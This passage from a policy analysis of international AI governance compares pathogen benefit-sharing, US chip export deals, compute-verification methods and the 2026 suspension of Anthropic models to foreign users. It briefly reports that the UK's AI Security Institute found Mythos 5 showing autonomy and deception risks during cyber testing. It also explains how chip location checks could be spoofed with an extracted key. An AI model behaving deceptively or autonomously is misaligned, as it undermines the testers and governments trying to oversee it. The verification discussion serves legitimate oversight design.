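1. Uganda's national laboratory gives the sample a permanent identifier and sends it to a better-equipped laboratory, perhaps abroad, which first accepts a standard contract.
2. That laboratory sequences the virus. The identifier carries over to the sequence, which goes into a database of Uganda's choice. This "node" can be national, regional or international.
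3. WHO runs a central catalogue that records what exists and which node has it. The catalogue contains no samples or sequences.
4. A vaccine company registers once and accepts the terms for using the data. It also signs a contract with WHO, committing 20% of its production, half as a donation and half at cost.
5. The company sends its analysis to the node, which runs it and returns only the results. Nobody can download the sequence itself, even in an emergency.
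6. The system logs each query against the identifier. A user who breaks the rules may get a warning, lose access or face a formal compliance process.

WHO would distribute the products according to need, regardless of which country had supplied the virus. "At cost" is stricter than the "affordable" price in Article 12. The ban on downloads may allow exceptions, since Shashikant and Ramakrishnan describe a version in which the country that supplied a sequence can permit others to download it.

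Critics, including the EU, say a system like this could slow scientists down. The Africa Group answers that the European Genomic Data Infrastructure already works across 22 countries and that such queries take about 5 to 30 minutes. This is evidence that the technology works, but the European network handles human genomes, where protecting patients' privacy justifies the extra effort. Researchers tracking an outbreak often have to compare thousands of sequences from many countries repeatedly, and the operator of each node could add its own terms.

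The claim that large-scale copying would be "structurally impossible" is too strong. The results users could take away include variant calls, which list where a virus differs from a known reference sequence. Anyone with the reference and a complete list can reconstruct much of the original sequence. The logs would record who requested the list, which improves on anonymous downloads, but users could still make a copy.

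A country also loses control over access to a virus's sequence once the virus crosses a border. If the Ugandan virus in the example reached Zurich, a laboratory there could publish its own sequence and no one would need Uganda's node. In 2026, researchers based in Switzerland were among the first to sequence the hantavirus behind an outbreak, and they published the sequence without restrictions. Ugandan and Congolese researchers made their Ebola sequences public but restricted how others could use them. Both teams used the Pathoplexus database, according to Health Policy Watch.

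### The hybrid model

The EU's slides, *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026), begin by accepting this. The system would be "non-exclusive", so Uganda could also share its virus outside it, on whatever terms it negotiated. Inside the system, Uganda would choose one of three routes, which the slides colour like traffic lights:

- Green: the recipient signs a shipping agreement with no benefit-sharing conditions.
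- Orange: the recipient also commits to signing a contract with WHO.
- Red: the recipient must sign that contract before it gets the virus.

Samples would travel through WHO's laboratory network with an identifier attached. Sequences would go to databases that WHO recognises. Some of these would require registration, while others would let users accept the terms anonymously with a click. If a pandemic emergency followed, manufacturers that had signed contracts would owe WHO a share of their products.

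The EU wants negotiators to compare a hybrid system with today's patchwork rather than with an ideal system that companies might refuse to join. That is a fair point, because a 20% commitment won't produce any vaccines if no company signs it. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Pandemic Talks* that Alexandra Finch of the Panel for a Global Public Health Convention also thinks a hybrid best reflects how scientists already share data and could bring in a wider range of benefits. But Finch would add enforceable obligations and identifiers that stay with the data.

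Most developing countries at the talks disliked the model. They argue that the green route breaks Article 12's promise to put access and benefit-sharing on an "equal footing", because the recipient owes nothing. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan add that the orange route has no deadline for signing and no penalty for failing to sign. The EU's own rules on genetic resources also let users receive a pathogen before agreeing a contract in an emergency, but they set a deadline for agreeing one. Copying that deadline into the annex would be an easy improvement.

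The choice of route also gives countries less bargaining power than it appears to. If the virus is circulating in five countries and one of them chooses green, companies can get it from that country. Suppliers of plants and microbes have the same problem under the Nagoya Protocol. The red route would work for a country that had a virus nobody else could get, as Indonesia did in 2007. It probably wouldn't work for long if the virus spread easily between people, which is a serious limitation in a treaty about pandemics.

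### Enforcing the duty when companies sell

James Love directs Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group that works on access to medicines. In a September 2026 note, he proposes that governments stop relying on access to samples and instead require any company that wants to register or sell a pandemic product in their country to show a binding agreement with WHO. The requirement would apply whether or not the company had used a shared sample or sequence, but would cover products only when they are used for the pathogen in question.

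Love gives three reasons. First, companies can often get a virus elsewhere, as they could with COVID-19, so offering access gives little leverage. Second, contracts that track each piece of data downstream make it harder for scientists to combine sequences with clinical or animal data. Third, tracing is getting harder as companies use AI to design drugs, because a model may have been trained on millions of public sequences and nobody can show that one of them led to a particular product.

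The first reason seems right for viruses that spread as easily as the one that causes COVID-19, though not for every pathogen. Influenza vaccine makers, for example, have kept paying WHO because they need its laboratories every year. The proposal also uses an existing office, the drug regulator, which knows which company is applying and for what product, so nobody has to trace the samples behind it. A company can find another source of a virus much more easily than it can replace the European market.

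But the threat would be hard to carry out during a pandemic, when a health minister would have to keep an effective vaccine from the country's own people because its maker hadn't signed a contract that mainly benefits others. Few ministers would do this, and the companies know it. Governments could apply the pressure earlier, for example by requiring the contract before they fund a company's research or place an advance order. Some delegations at the informal talks similarly suggested research money, support for clinical trials and perhaps public procurement as further reasons for companies to sign.

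The proposal also depends on the governments with the largest markets, most of which are resisting binding obligations now. Love says the opposition comes from countries that don't want to enforce the rule or don't expect others to, and concedes that governments could ignore it. Developing countries would be trading weak leverage of their own for stronger leverage that others control. They have reason to be careful, because the Cali Fund took in about $7,000 while governments had yet to pass laws.

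Defenders of the link between access and benefits would rather strengthen it. Masisi and Weinstein want companies' obligations written into the annex now, because countries negotiate badly once a crisis has started. *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), from the South Centre, a think tank that developing countries set up, proposes that countries' own obligations begin only after a minimum number of manufacturers have joined. This would give rich governments a reason to press their companies to join, since access to pathogens would not be guaranteed until enough had.

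The two approaches are compatible. Love describes the sales rule as a floor and would still let WHO attach conditions to samples. Using both seems better than choosing one, because conditions on access give the most leverage when a pathogen is rare, while the sales rule gives the most when it is common.

### The case against trading at all

Hampton, Eccleston-Turner, Rourke and a fourth author make a more basic objection in *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty*, written in 2023 while the agreement was still a draft. They argue that better drafting cannot save access-and-benefit-sharing, because a trade cannot produce equity. They add that thirty years of such trades in plants and animals have raised too little money. Citing the principle of solidarity, they would separate the sharing of viruses from the distribution of vaccines, as Eccleston-Turner and Rourke also proposed in 2021.

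Article 12 partly addresses this by having WHO distribute its share by risk and need, so a country with no outbreak of its own could still receive doses. The trade would determine how much vaccine WHO gets without affecting which countries receive it.

The point about money is harder to answer, but solidarity has a poor record too. The authors themselves describe how rich governments called for fair distribution during COVID-19 while buying far more doses than they needed. There is little reason to expect the same governments to behave better next time if they owe nothing. A binding duty to provide vaccine without a trade would be fairer than anything now under negotiation, but governments that resist a binding duty even in exchange for samples seem unlikely to accept one without that exchange.

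Halabi and Gostin, in *The New WHO Pandemic Treaty and Global Health Governance*, suggest a middle option. They borrow the principle from climate talks that all countries share responsibility, but those that gained most should carry more of it. Countries that host drug companies would pay more of the system's costs, and any company that is based in a rich country and used shared material would have to donate products in an emergency. They also point out that the agreement gives its members no power to sanction a government that breaks the rules, which is a weakness in all of these designs.

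### The American side deals

The United States announced its withdrawal from WHO in January 2025 and dropped out of the talks. It has since negotiated separately with developing countries, offering health aid and sometimes commercial deals in return for pathogen samples and outbreak data. Morich counted 15 such agreements by late January 2026. By late April there were nearly three dozen, according to Health Policy Watch.

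The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, 2026) says the money would mainly support health systems and donated or subsidised supplies. The deals contain no concrete promise of access to products that companies develop from the samples. South Centre's *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* (2025) advised African governments not to accept the terms on samples and data, and to respond as a region. PEPFAR is the American programme that pays for much of Africa's HIV treatment.

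Kenya's High Court suspended the data-sharing part of the country's agreement in December 2025. Zimbabwe broke off negotiations in February 2026, objecting that it would hand over samples and data with no guarantee of access to the resulting vaccines or treatments. But most governments that received an offer had good reason to accept it. The aid funds clinics that are already open, whereas the annex offers a share of future vaccines from companies that haven't signed any agreement.

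Each deal slightly weakens the common bargain. If the US government has already obtained a virus through a bilateral agreement, it can pass the virus to American companies, which then have less reason to sign a contract with WHO. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute, writing in Health Policy Watch, compares such deals to termites in the wood of a house still under construction. Morich also reports a worry that countries may become too dependent on American money to share data freely with WHO or their neighbours. MSF expects the deals to push the Geneva talks towards weaker benefit-sharing.

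An annex can still serve a purpose alongside them, because a country can usually send the same virus to two places. But they make it harder to deliver the control promised under the federated model, and they strengthen Love's case for enforcing obligations where companies sell.

### Designing the AI trade

The annex shows the risk of agreeing on duties before settling what states will receive in return. If an AI agreement required chip registers and inspections but left model access to a future annex, less-capable states would either refuse to sign or insist, as WHO's members did, that nothing take effect until the annex was done. Even incident reporting would then have to wait. The South Centre's threshold is a better approach. The agreement could come into force with incident reporting alone, and inspections could begin once enough frontier developers had signed contracts to provide model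 access.

The federated model resembles a hosted AI model, except that in the AI trade the frontier AI states would be the ones insisting on keeping custody. They would also face the Africa Group's problem, since a rival can train its own model on another model's answers, much as a scientist can rebuild a sequence from a list of variants.

Love's sales rule may suit AI better than medicine. Companies sell AI services year-round, so a government could ask for proof of a contract with the international body long before any emergency, when refusing a supplier would be inconvenient but not deadly. Several large markets would still need to adopt the rule, because a developer could give up sales in one small country but probably not in India and the EU together.

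Side deals are likely to be a bigger problem for AI than for vaccines. The United States wants virus samples from many countries, but it can control where advanced chips go with the cooperation of only a few that have large data centres or useful locations. It could offer chips and models directly to those countries, on its own security terms. The states left to negotiate a common agreement would then be those whose participation matters least to the frontier AI states.

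## AI chips in return for security and reporting conditions

The United States has already designed such a trade for chips, with its own government both controlling access and checking compliance. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the Diffusion Rule). It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed this requirement for countries and companies that met certain conditions. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, starting with a worldwide restriction gave Washington leverage because data-centre companies had to accept its terms to get an exemption.

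The Trump administration withdrew the rule before exporters had to comply, so nobody knows how many governments would have taken the offer.

### One country's allowance

Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) lists the rule's three tiers of countries. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, which could buy chips almost freely. Tier 3 was China, Russia, Iran and other places for which officials would normally refuse a licence. Tier 2 was every other country, including Poland, a NATO ally, as well as Kenya and Saudi Arabia.

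Each Tier 2 country had a cap on the computing power it could import under ordinary licences from 2025 to 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, set the cap at 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the values it processes. Officials would normally approve applications that kept a country within its cap and refuse any that would exceed it.

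Kazakhstan, for example, was in Tier 2. An Nvidia H100, then a standard chip for training large models, has a TPP of about 15,800.

- Without an agreement, Kazakhstan could import 790 million ÷ 15,800, or about 50,000 H100s.
- With an agreement, its cap could double to 1.58 billion TPP, or about 100,000 H100s.

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the same totals, which would be smaller for newer chips. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so Kazakhstan could have bought about 22,000 B200s without an agreement and 44,000 with one.

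To qualify for the larger cap, a government had to promise to protect the chips in a way that suited American national security interests. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says these agreements would align a country's export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. The US government would decide whether the promises were good enough.

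Small orders did not count towards the cap. A single buyer could import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, which would have been enough for most universities and hospitals.

### Conditions on approved data-centre operators

The largest allowances went to companies that BIS had vetted. An approved national operator could buy the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years, more than three times Kazakhstan's doubled cap. These chips did not count towards the cap. In some cases BIS would approve an operator only after its host government had signed an agreement. For a country with a serious data-centre company, that approval was probably worth more than the 50,000 chips gained by doubling the cap.

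Companies based in Tier 1 could apply for a broader approval to place up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing capacity in any one Tier 2 country. Kazakhstan might therefore have gained a large data centre that an American company owned and controlled.

Approved operators had to follow security guidelines on ownership, data, software, networks and suppliers. Rhodium Group notes that they also had to give BIS a plan for limiting Chinese equipment and regularly report where they had deployed their chips. Unless BIS agreed, they could not train the most advanced closed models outside Tier 1, or rent out chips to companies from outside Tier 1 to train such models. The rule defined the most advanced models as those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

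This was a real limit on frontier training, though it was a hundred times the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in the draft superintelligence treaty. Companies in the United States and its closest allies could still train models of any size at home. BIS would have written the conditions, approved the operators and checked their reports, and Kazakhstan would have had no outside body to complain to.

### Why the rule was rescinded

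On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements took effect, BIS announced it would rescind the rule. It told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, had opposed the rule from the start.

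The complaint about status was reasonable. Before January 2025, buyers in Brazil and Poland did not need a licence for these chips. Had their governments signed an agreement, they would have been making promises to recover part of the access they had before. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, called the caps unprecedented. A government might well have made the same promises more readily in return for something new.

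### The Gulf agreements

The Trump administration turned to deals with individual countries. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. It also promised to fund data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. Reuters reported a preliminary plan to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Under ordinary licences, the Diffusion Rule would have allowed 100,000 over three years to a Tier 2 country with an agreement.

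In November 2025 the Commerce Department gave its first large approvals for Gulf companies, authorising exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one. By the Diffusion Rule's measure of computing power, each company's allocation was equivalent to more than 80,000 H100s. The department said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, which it would monitor. It did not publish the full terms, so outsiders cannot tell how often anyone inspects the data centres or what would lead Washington to stop deliveries.

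Gulf governments could pay partly in investment, and they had plenty of energy for data centres. Few other less-capable states could offer as much.

### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program promotes packages that combine chips, data storage, models, security and applications. The call for proposals ran from 1 April to 30 June 2026, with a target of deciding within 60 days of a complete application (Federal Register, 2026). According to Mondaq's *US Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, some groups of companies would keep a standard package ready for any approved customer, while others would respond to particular opportunities abroad.

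Most of the published conditions apply to the sellers. The lead company must be American, and the program presumes that at least 51% of the hardware will be too, according to PolicyRisk, which summarises federal regulations. In return, the US government may help with introductions and financing and prioritise export-licence applications, but it guarantees none of these. The Commerce Department chooses the packages. A foreign government that buys one takes on no general duty to report incidents or limit training, and gets no assurance that supply will continue.

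### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group, launched in December 2025, that aims to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and other things AI companies need. In its founding declaration, as published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, members say they will "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full range of AI technology. They also agree to cooperate in protecting sensitive technology. Both commitments are loose, and neither is conditional on the other.

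Ten more countries joined the group on 25 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. That week, 35 countries signed a separate Declaration on AI Opportunity, which committed them to favour growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). When asked about that month's export-control order against Anthropic, a State Department representative said that protecting critical technology was compatible with American dominance, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

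The group's most detailed security text is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. Its signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed on two categories of assets to protect: sensitive technologies that a hostile government could exploit, and infrastructure such as ports, power grids and communications networks. They also proposed five working groups, including one on supply-chain hubs and another on AI security and resilience.

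The declaration creates no treaty obligations or automatic trade restrictions, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out. It names no inspectors, and each government enforces its own policies. The United States planned a $250 million fund for the group's projects, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the State Department had spent.

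The State Department's planned "Silicon Highway" would come closer to an actual check. It would start in Panama, where customs officers would use cryptographic records and AI risk assessments to decide which sensitive shipments to inspect, and approved shippers would get faster processing. The department offered up to $50 million, but Bureaucracy Times had found no record of an award by 17 November. The system might catch smuggled chips at a port, but it wouldn't show how owners used their chips.

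Membership can also provoke public opposition at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

### Current licences

Outside these arrangements, the United States still controls many chip exports through individual licences. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said in Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* that the department helps review every licence for advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. In January 2026 BIS began considering H200 exports to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. Buyers had to show that they screened their customers and could prevent unauthorised remote use, and an independent laboratory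 in the United States had to test the chips.

These conditions are useful, but selling the H200 to China weakens the offer to other countries. A small country might reasonably ask why it should promise loyalty to get chips that Washington also sells to America's main rival. Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a similar complaint in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its export rules even though India had not signed the treaty.

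Chip-security rules could eventually make location checks a condition of sale. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, proposed requiring them for exported AI chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate which country a chip was in.

### What a small state would have to show

Suppose Kazakhstan had three data centres with 4,000 H100s each and joined an agreement that restricted large training runs. Its operators would enter every chip in a register by serial number. Manufacturers would report each shipment, and owners would report when they sold, moved or scrapped a chip. If a manufacturer reported sending 4,000 chips and the register listed only 3,900, inspectors would ask about the other 100.

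*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven included a chip register and seven included on-site inspectors, but only two had measures to detect illegal chip trading. Omitting such measures is a serious flaw, because a register misses any chips that go unreported.

Finding undeclared chips is difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It identified the buildings housing only 15% of the total, although it was looking only for large sites. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss all three sites in this example.

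Manufacturers are easier to watch because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and only three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only when a country joined.

### A location check by signal delay

A trusted server can help verify a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the round-trip time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

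Say one of Kazakhstan's data centres is in Almaty, which is more than 250 km from the Chinese border, and the server is in the same city. If the answer arrives after 2 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 1 millisecond travelling each way:

1 millisecond × 200 km per millisecond = 200 km

The chip is therefore within 200 km of the server and cannot be in China. If a smuggler had taken it to Ürümqi, about 860 km away, the response would have taken at least 8.6 milliseconds.

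A slow response is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one. Fibre cables rarely follow a straight line and network equipment adds delay, so a chip in Almaty might also take 9 milliseconds to respond. The check works best with a nearby server, which somebody has to install and protect.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies the chip's secret key as the main security weakness of the location check. Anyone who extracted the key could use it in a small device in Almaty that answers in place of the real chip, which could be running in Ürümqi. But the method can reveal only a general location and doesn't require foreigners to enter the building, which might make it easier for a government to accept.

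### Visits and usage records

Inspectors could already visit the three sites, count the chips, check their serial numbers against the register and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any.

To find out what the chips were doing, they would need records of chip-hours, meaning the number of chips in use multiplied by the hours they run. Suppose each H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed. All 12,000 chips together would take:

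- 35 minutes to reach 10²² FLOP, above which the draft treaty requires monitoring
- about two and a half days to reach 10²⁴, its ceiling
- 24 days to reach 10²⁵
- eight months to reach 10²⁶

A 10²⁴ run would use about 700,000 chip-hours. Kazakhstan's chips would supply 8.6 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for about 92% of those hours to rule out such a run that month. If the limit were 10²⁶, they could rule out a run that large over the same period from the size of the data centres alone. The choice of limit therefore largely determines how intrusive inspections have to be.

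Operators could also give inspectors a sample of their declared work to rerun in a data centre that both sides trusted. If the results matched, the records would be more believable. But few governments have a data centre that a rival would trust with its secrets.

### What works now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods by how close they are to use. Cloud companies' billing records are ready to use. They show which chips a customer used and for how long, but they miss private data centres and customers who split their work between providers. Identity checks on large customers are close to ready. Electricity meters can reveal a large computing site but cannot by themselves distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modelling.

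In a test using cooperative data centres, software that classifies computing work identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to disguise a training run, which is the case that matters most for a treaty.

Meters inside the chips would be more useful but are still at the research stage. H100s already count their operations, but the counters are meant for debugging and an owner may be able to tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Methods for cryptographically proving what a developer trained are also immature.

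Limiting the connections between chips may be a practical stopgap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links outside it. Operators could still use the chips to answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently share the data needed to train a large model together. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the operator's code. Accepting these conditions seems like a small sacrifice for a country that mainly wants to use AI.

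### Where proposals draw the line

Governments have chosen much higher thresholds than those in the draft treaty. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties, including serious incident reporting, on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report computing clusters that had fast enough internal connections and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the full rated speed of 100,000 H100s. Ansari points out that in both cases governments relied on companies to report their own figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

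Most of the less capable states would have little to report if thresholds were high. But as algorithms improve, governments would have to lower the thresholds, bringing smaller data centres into the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that at lower thresholds, inspectors could still monitor known sites and new chips but would eventually be unable to find hidden facilities. By then, an agreement would depend much more on cooperation from countries like Kazakhstan, giving them more bargaining power.

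### Alignment or safety?

These deals can easily be read as rewards for siding with the United States against China. The Diffusion Rule favoured allies and tried to keep Chinese equipment out of data centres. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the group of the same name as an attempt to draw a political and material boundary. The Jerusalem Post describes a draft letter in which the State Department went further, pressing the 35 signatories of the June declaration to choose between Washington and Beijing. Kazakhstan, a Pax Silica member, had also joined China's coalition.

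*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from China's Science and Technology Daily, calls Pax Silica an "exclusive small circle". A Chinese state newspaper could be expected to make this criticism, but the published commitments partly support it. They protect technology from theft and diversion but include little about dangerous models or failures of control. The June declaration even called for governments to avoid strict regulation, which could make it harder for them to demand safety tests later.

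Still, a policy aimed at China can produce safety benefits. Secure data centres make it harder for criminals as well as Chinese agents to steal model weights. Chip records would help inspectors look for an illegal training run, even if the records were originally collected for another reason. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also notes that export controls can concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to cooperate for monitoring to work.

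But those records go to Washington, and other governments cannot use them to check American companies, so Kazakhstan could comply fully and learn nothing about a training run in Texas. China has no reason to trust a register that its rival controls, and a country that wants good relations with both might avoid such a register. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, said that much of the world would probably come to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin. But a government that preferred Chinese models could still need American chips.

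The objection is therefore mostly right about what Washington has been getting in return for chips, although many of the same conditions could serve a safety agreement. Future chip deals could require operators to send their chip records to an international body as well as to BIS, and to report serious AI incidents. This would add little work for Kazakhstan. The United States would have to make the larger concession of putting its own data centres in the same register.

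## The June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to Anthropic's models

A buyer who falls out with a supplier keeps any chips already delivered but can lose access to a hosted model the same day. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from the two newest models made by Anthropic, an American developer, and the company responded by switching both off for everyone.

Governments wanted these models mainly for cyber defence. In April, Anthropic had given about 50 organisations Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had comparable tools. By the start of June, the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

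### From the offer to the return

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea among the countries. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was to be the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

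The expansion that day was for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 a week later. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey are therefore mistaken when they write in *Access is Not Safety* that European bodies gained access to Mythos 5 that day. ENISA had only been offered access, and the two sides were still working out how the agency could use the model securely, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

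On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale, with extra safeguards against using it for hacking.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From then on, it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, wherever that person was, including its own foreign employees. The Commerce Department threatened the company with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

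Anthropic's other models remained available, so most customers could switch to a slightly older one. Some early Glasswing partners, including Dragos and Cisco, also kept Mythos Preview (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Both companies are American, so their access doesn't show whether partners abroad kept theirs. ENISA lost its access before it had begun to use it.

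Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, sought an exemption. According to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, one source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment. Officials indicated that any relief would more likely apply to every country.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex to a second letter. All of these organisations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

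Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. ENISA got it only in September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), about 100 days after Anthropic's offer. The controls were in force for 18 of those days. For the rest, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over foreign partners and negotiating with the EU. By then, in September, there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

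### What became of "trusted partners"

A few days after the order, leaders at the G7 summit in Evian, France, discussed letting selected "trusted partners" use advanced American models. Much of the discussion was with Lutnick, on the sidelines of a dinner. The partners could be countries or companies, according to a diplomatic source cited in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. President Macron discussed the idea with other leaders and technology executives, but Washington made no commitment, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*.

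The idea survived as an American list of approved organisations. An executive order of 2 June had already invited developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release and to work with officials on choosing trusted partners for early access (S&P Global, 2026). By July, Anthropic and OpenAI needed official approval for their lists of partners, according to CNBC's sources, cited in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), though the White House called participation voluntary. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America.

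Public sources don't establish whether any foreign government has a guarantee of access. ENISA's experience suggests that the EU doesn't, since the agency got one model after months of talks and was refused that model's successor. The EU also seems to have promised little in return. The known negotiations covered secure handling of the model, but not incident reports, chip records or limits on training.

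Anthropic made the larger promises, and it made them to Washington. It agreed to look for security risks and report them, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases future ones. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose controls if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed. Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help them run tests, and significant computing power.

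An international inspectorate would want much the same commitments. Some of Anthropic's commitments extended nearly two years of earlier cooperation. But the US government secured the package in under three weeks, after showing it could stop Anthropic from selling its best product anywhere, a threat few other governments could match.

The EU has some leverage of its own, because the European Commission has been able to demand access to models under the AI Act since 2 August. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 less than six weeks later, though there is no evidence that the new power was the reason. The power would be of limited use against another American order, because Anthropic could not legally comply with both the order and the Commission's demand.

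### The dispute over British testing

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, wants access so it can test what models can do and how people might misuse them. Leading developers have voluntarily let it run such tests before they release their models.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Developers can again share models with AISI early, but the reversal doesn't require them to.

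This brief dispute may matter more for international oversight than the June order. An agreement might require extra precautions for any model that could break into a well-defended network, and someone would then have to find out which models could. If only the developer and its own government had access to a model, every other member would be relying on two parties with an interest in the answer. The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI exports.

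If a tester gets past a safeguard before release, the developer can repair it before customers or attackers have the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), AISI was among the organisations that tried to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

AISI has also found dangers that customers might never notice. In July it reported alarming behaviour by Mythos 5 during cyber testing, and said it had never before seen risks around autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey use this finding to argue that access to a model doesn't make a country safe. That is true of a customer's access, but outsiders know about the behaviour only because AISI had access as an evaluator.

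Chatham House adds that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would share in a crisis. The International Atomic Energy Agency could at least tell Iran that it had no right to suspend inspections, but AISI has no comparable right to test an American model.

### The American case

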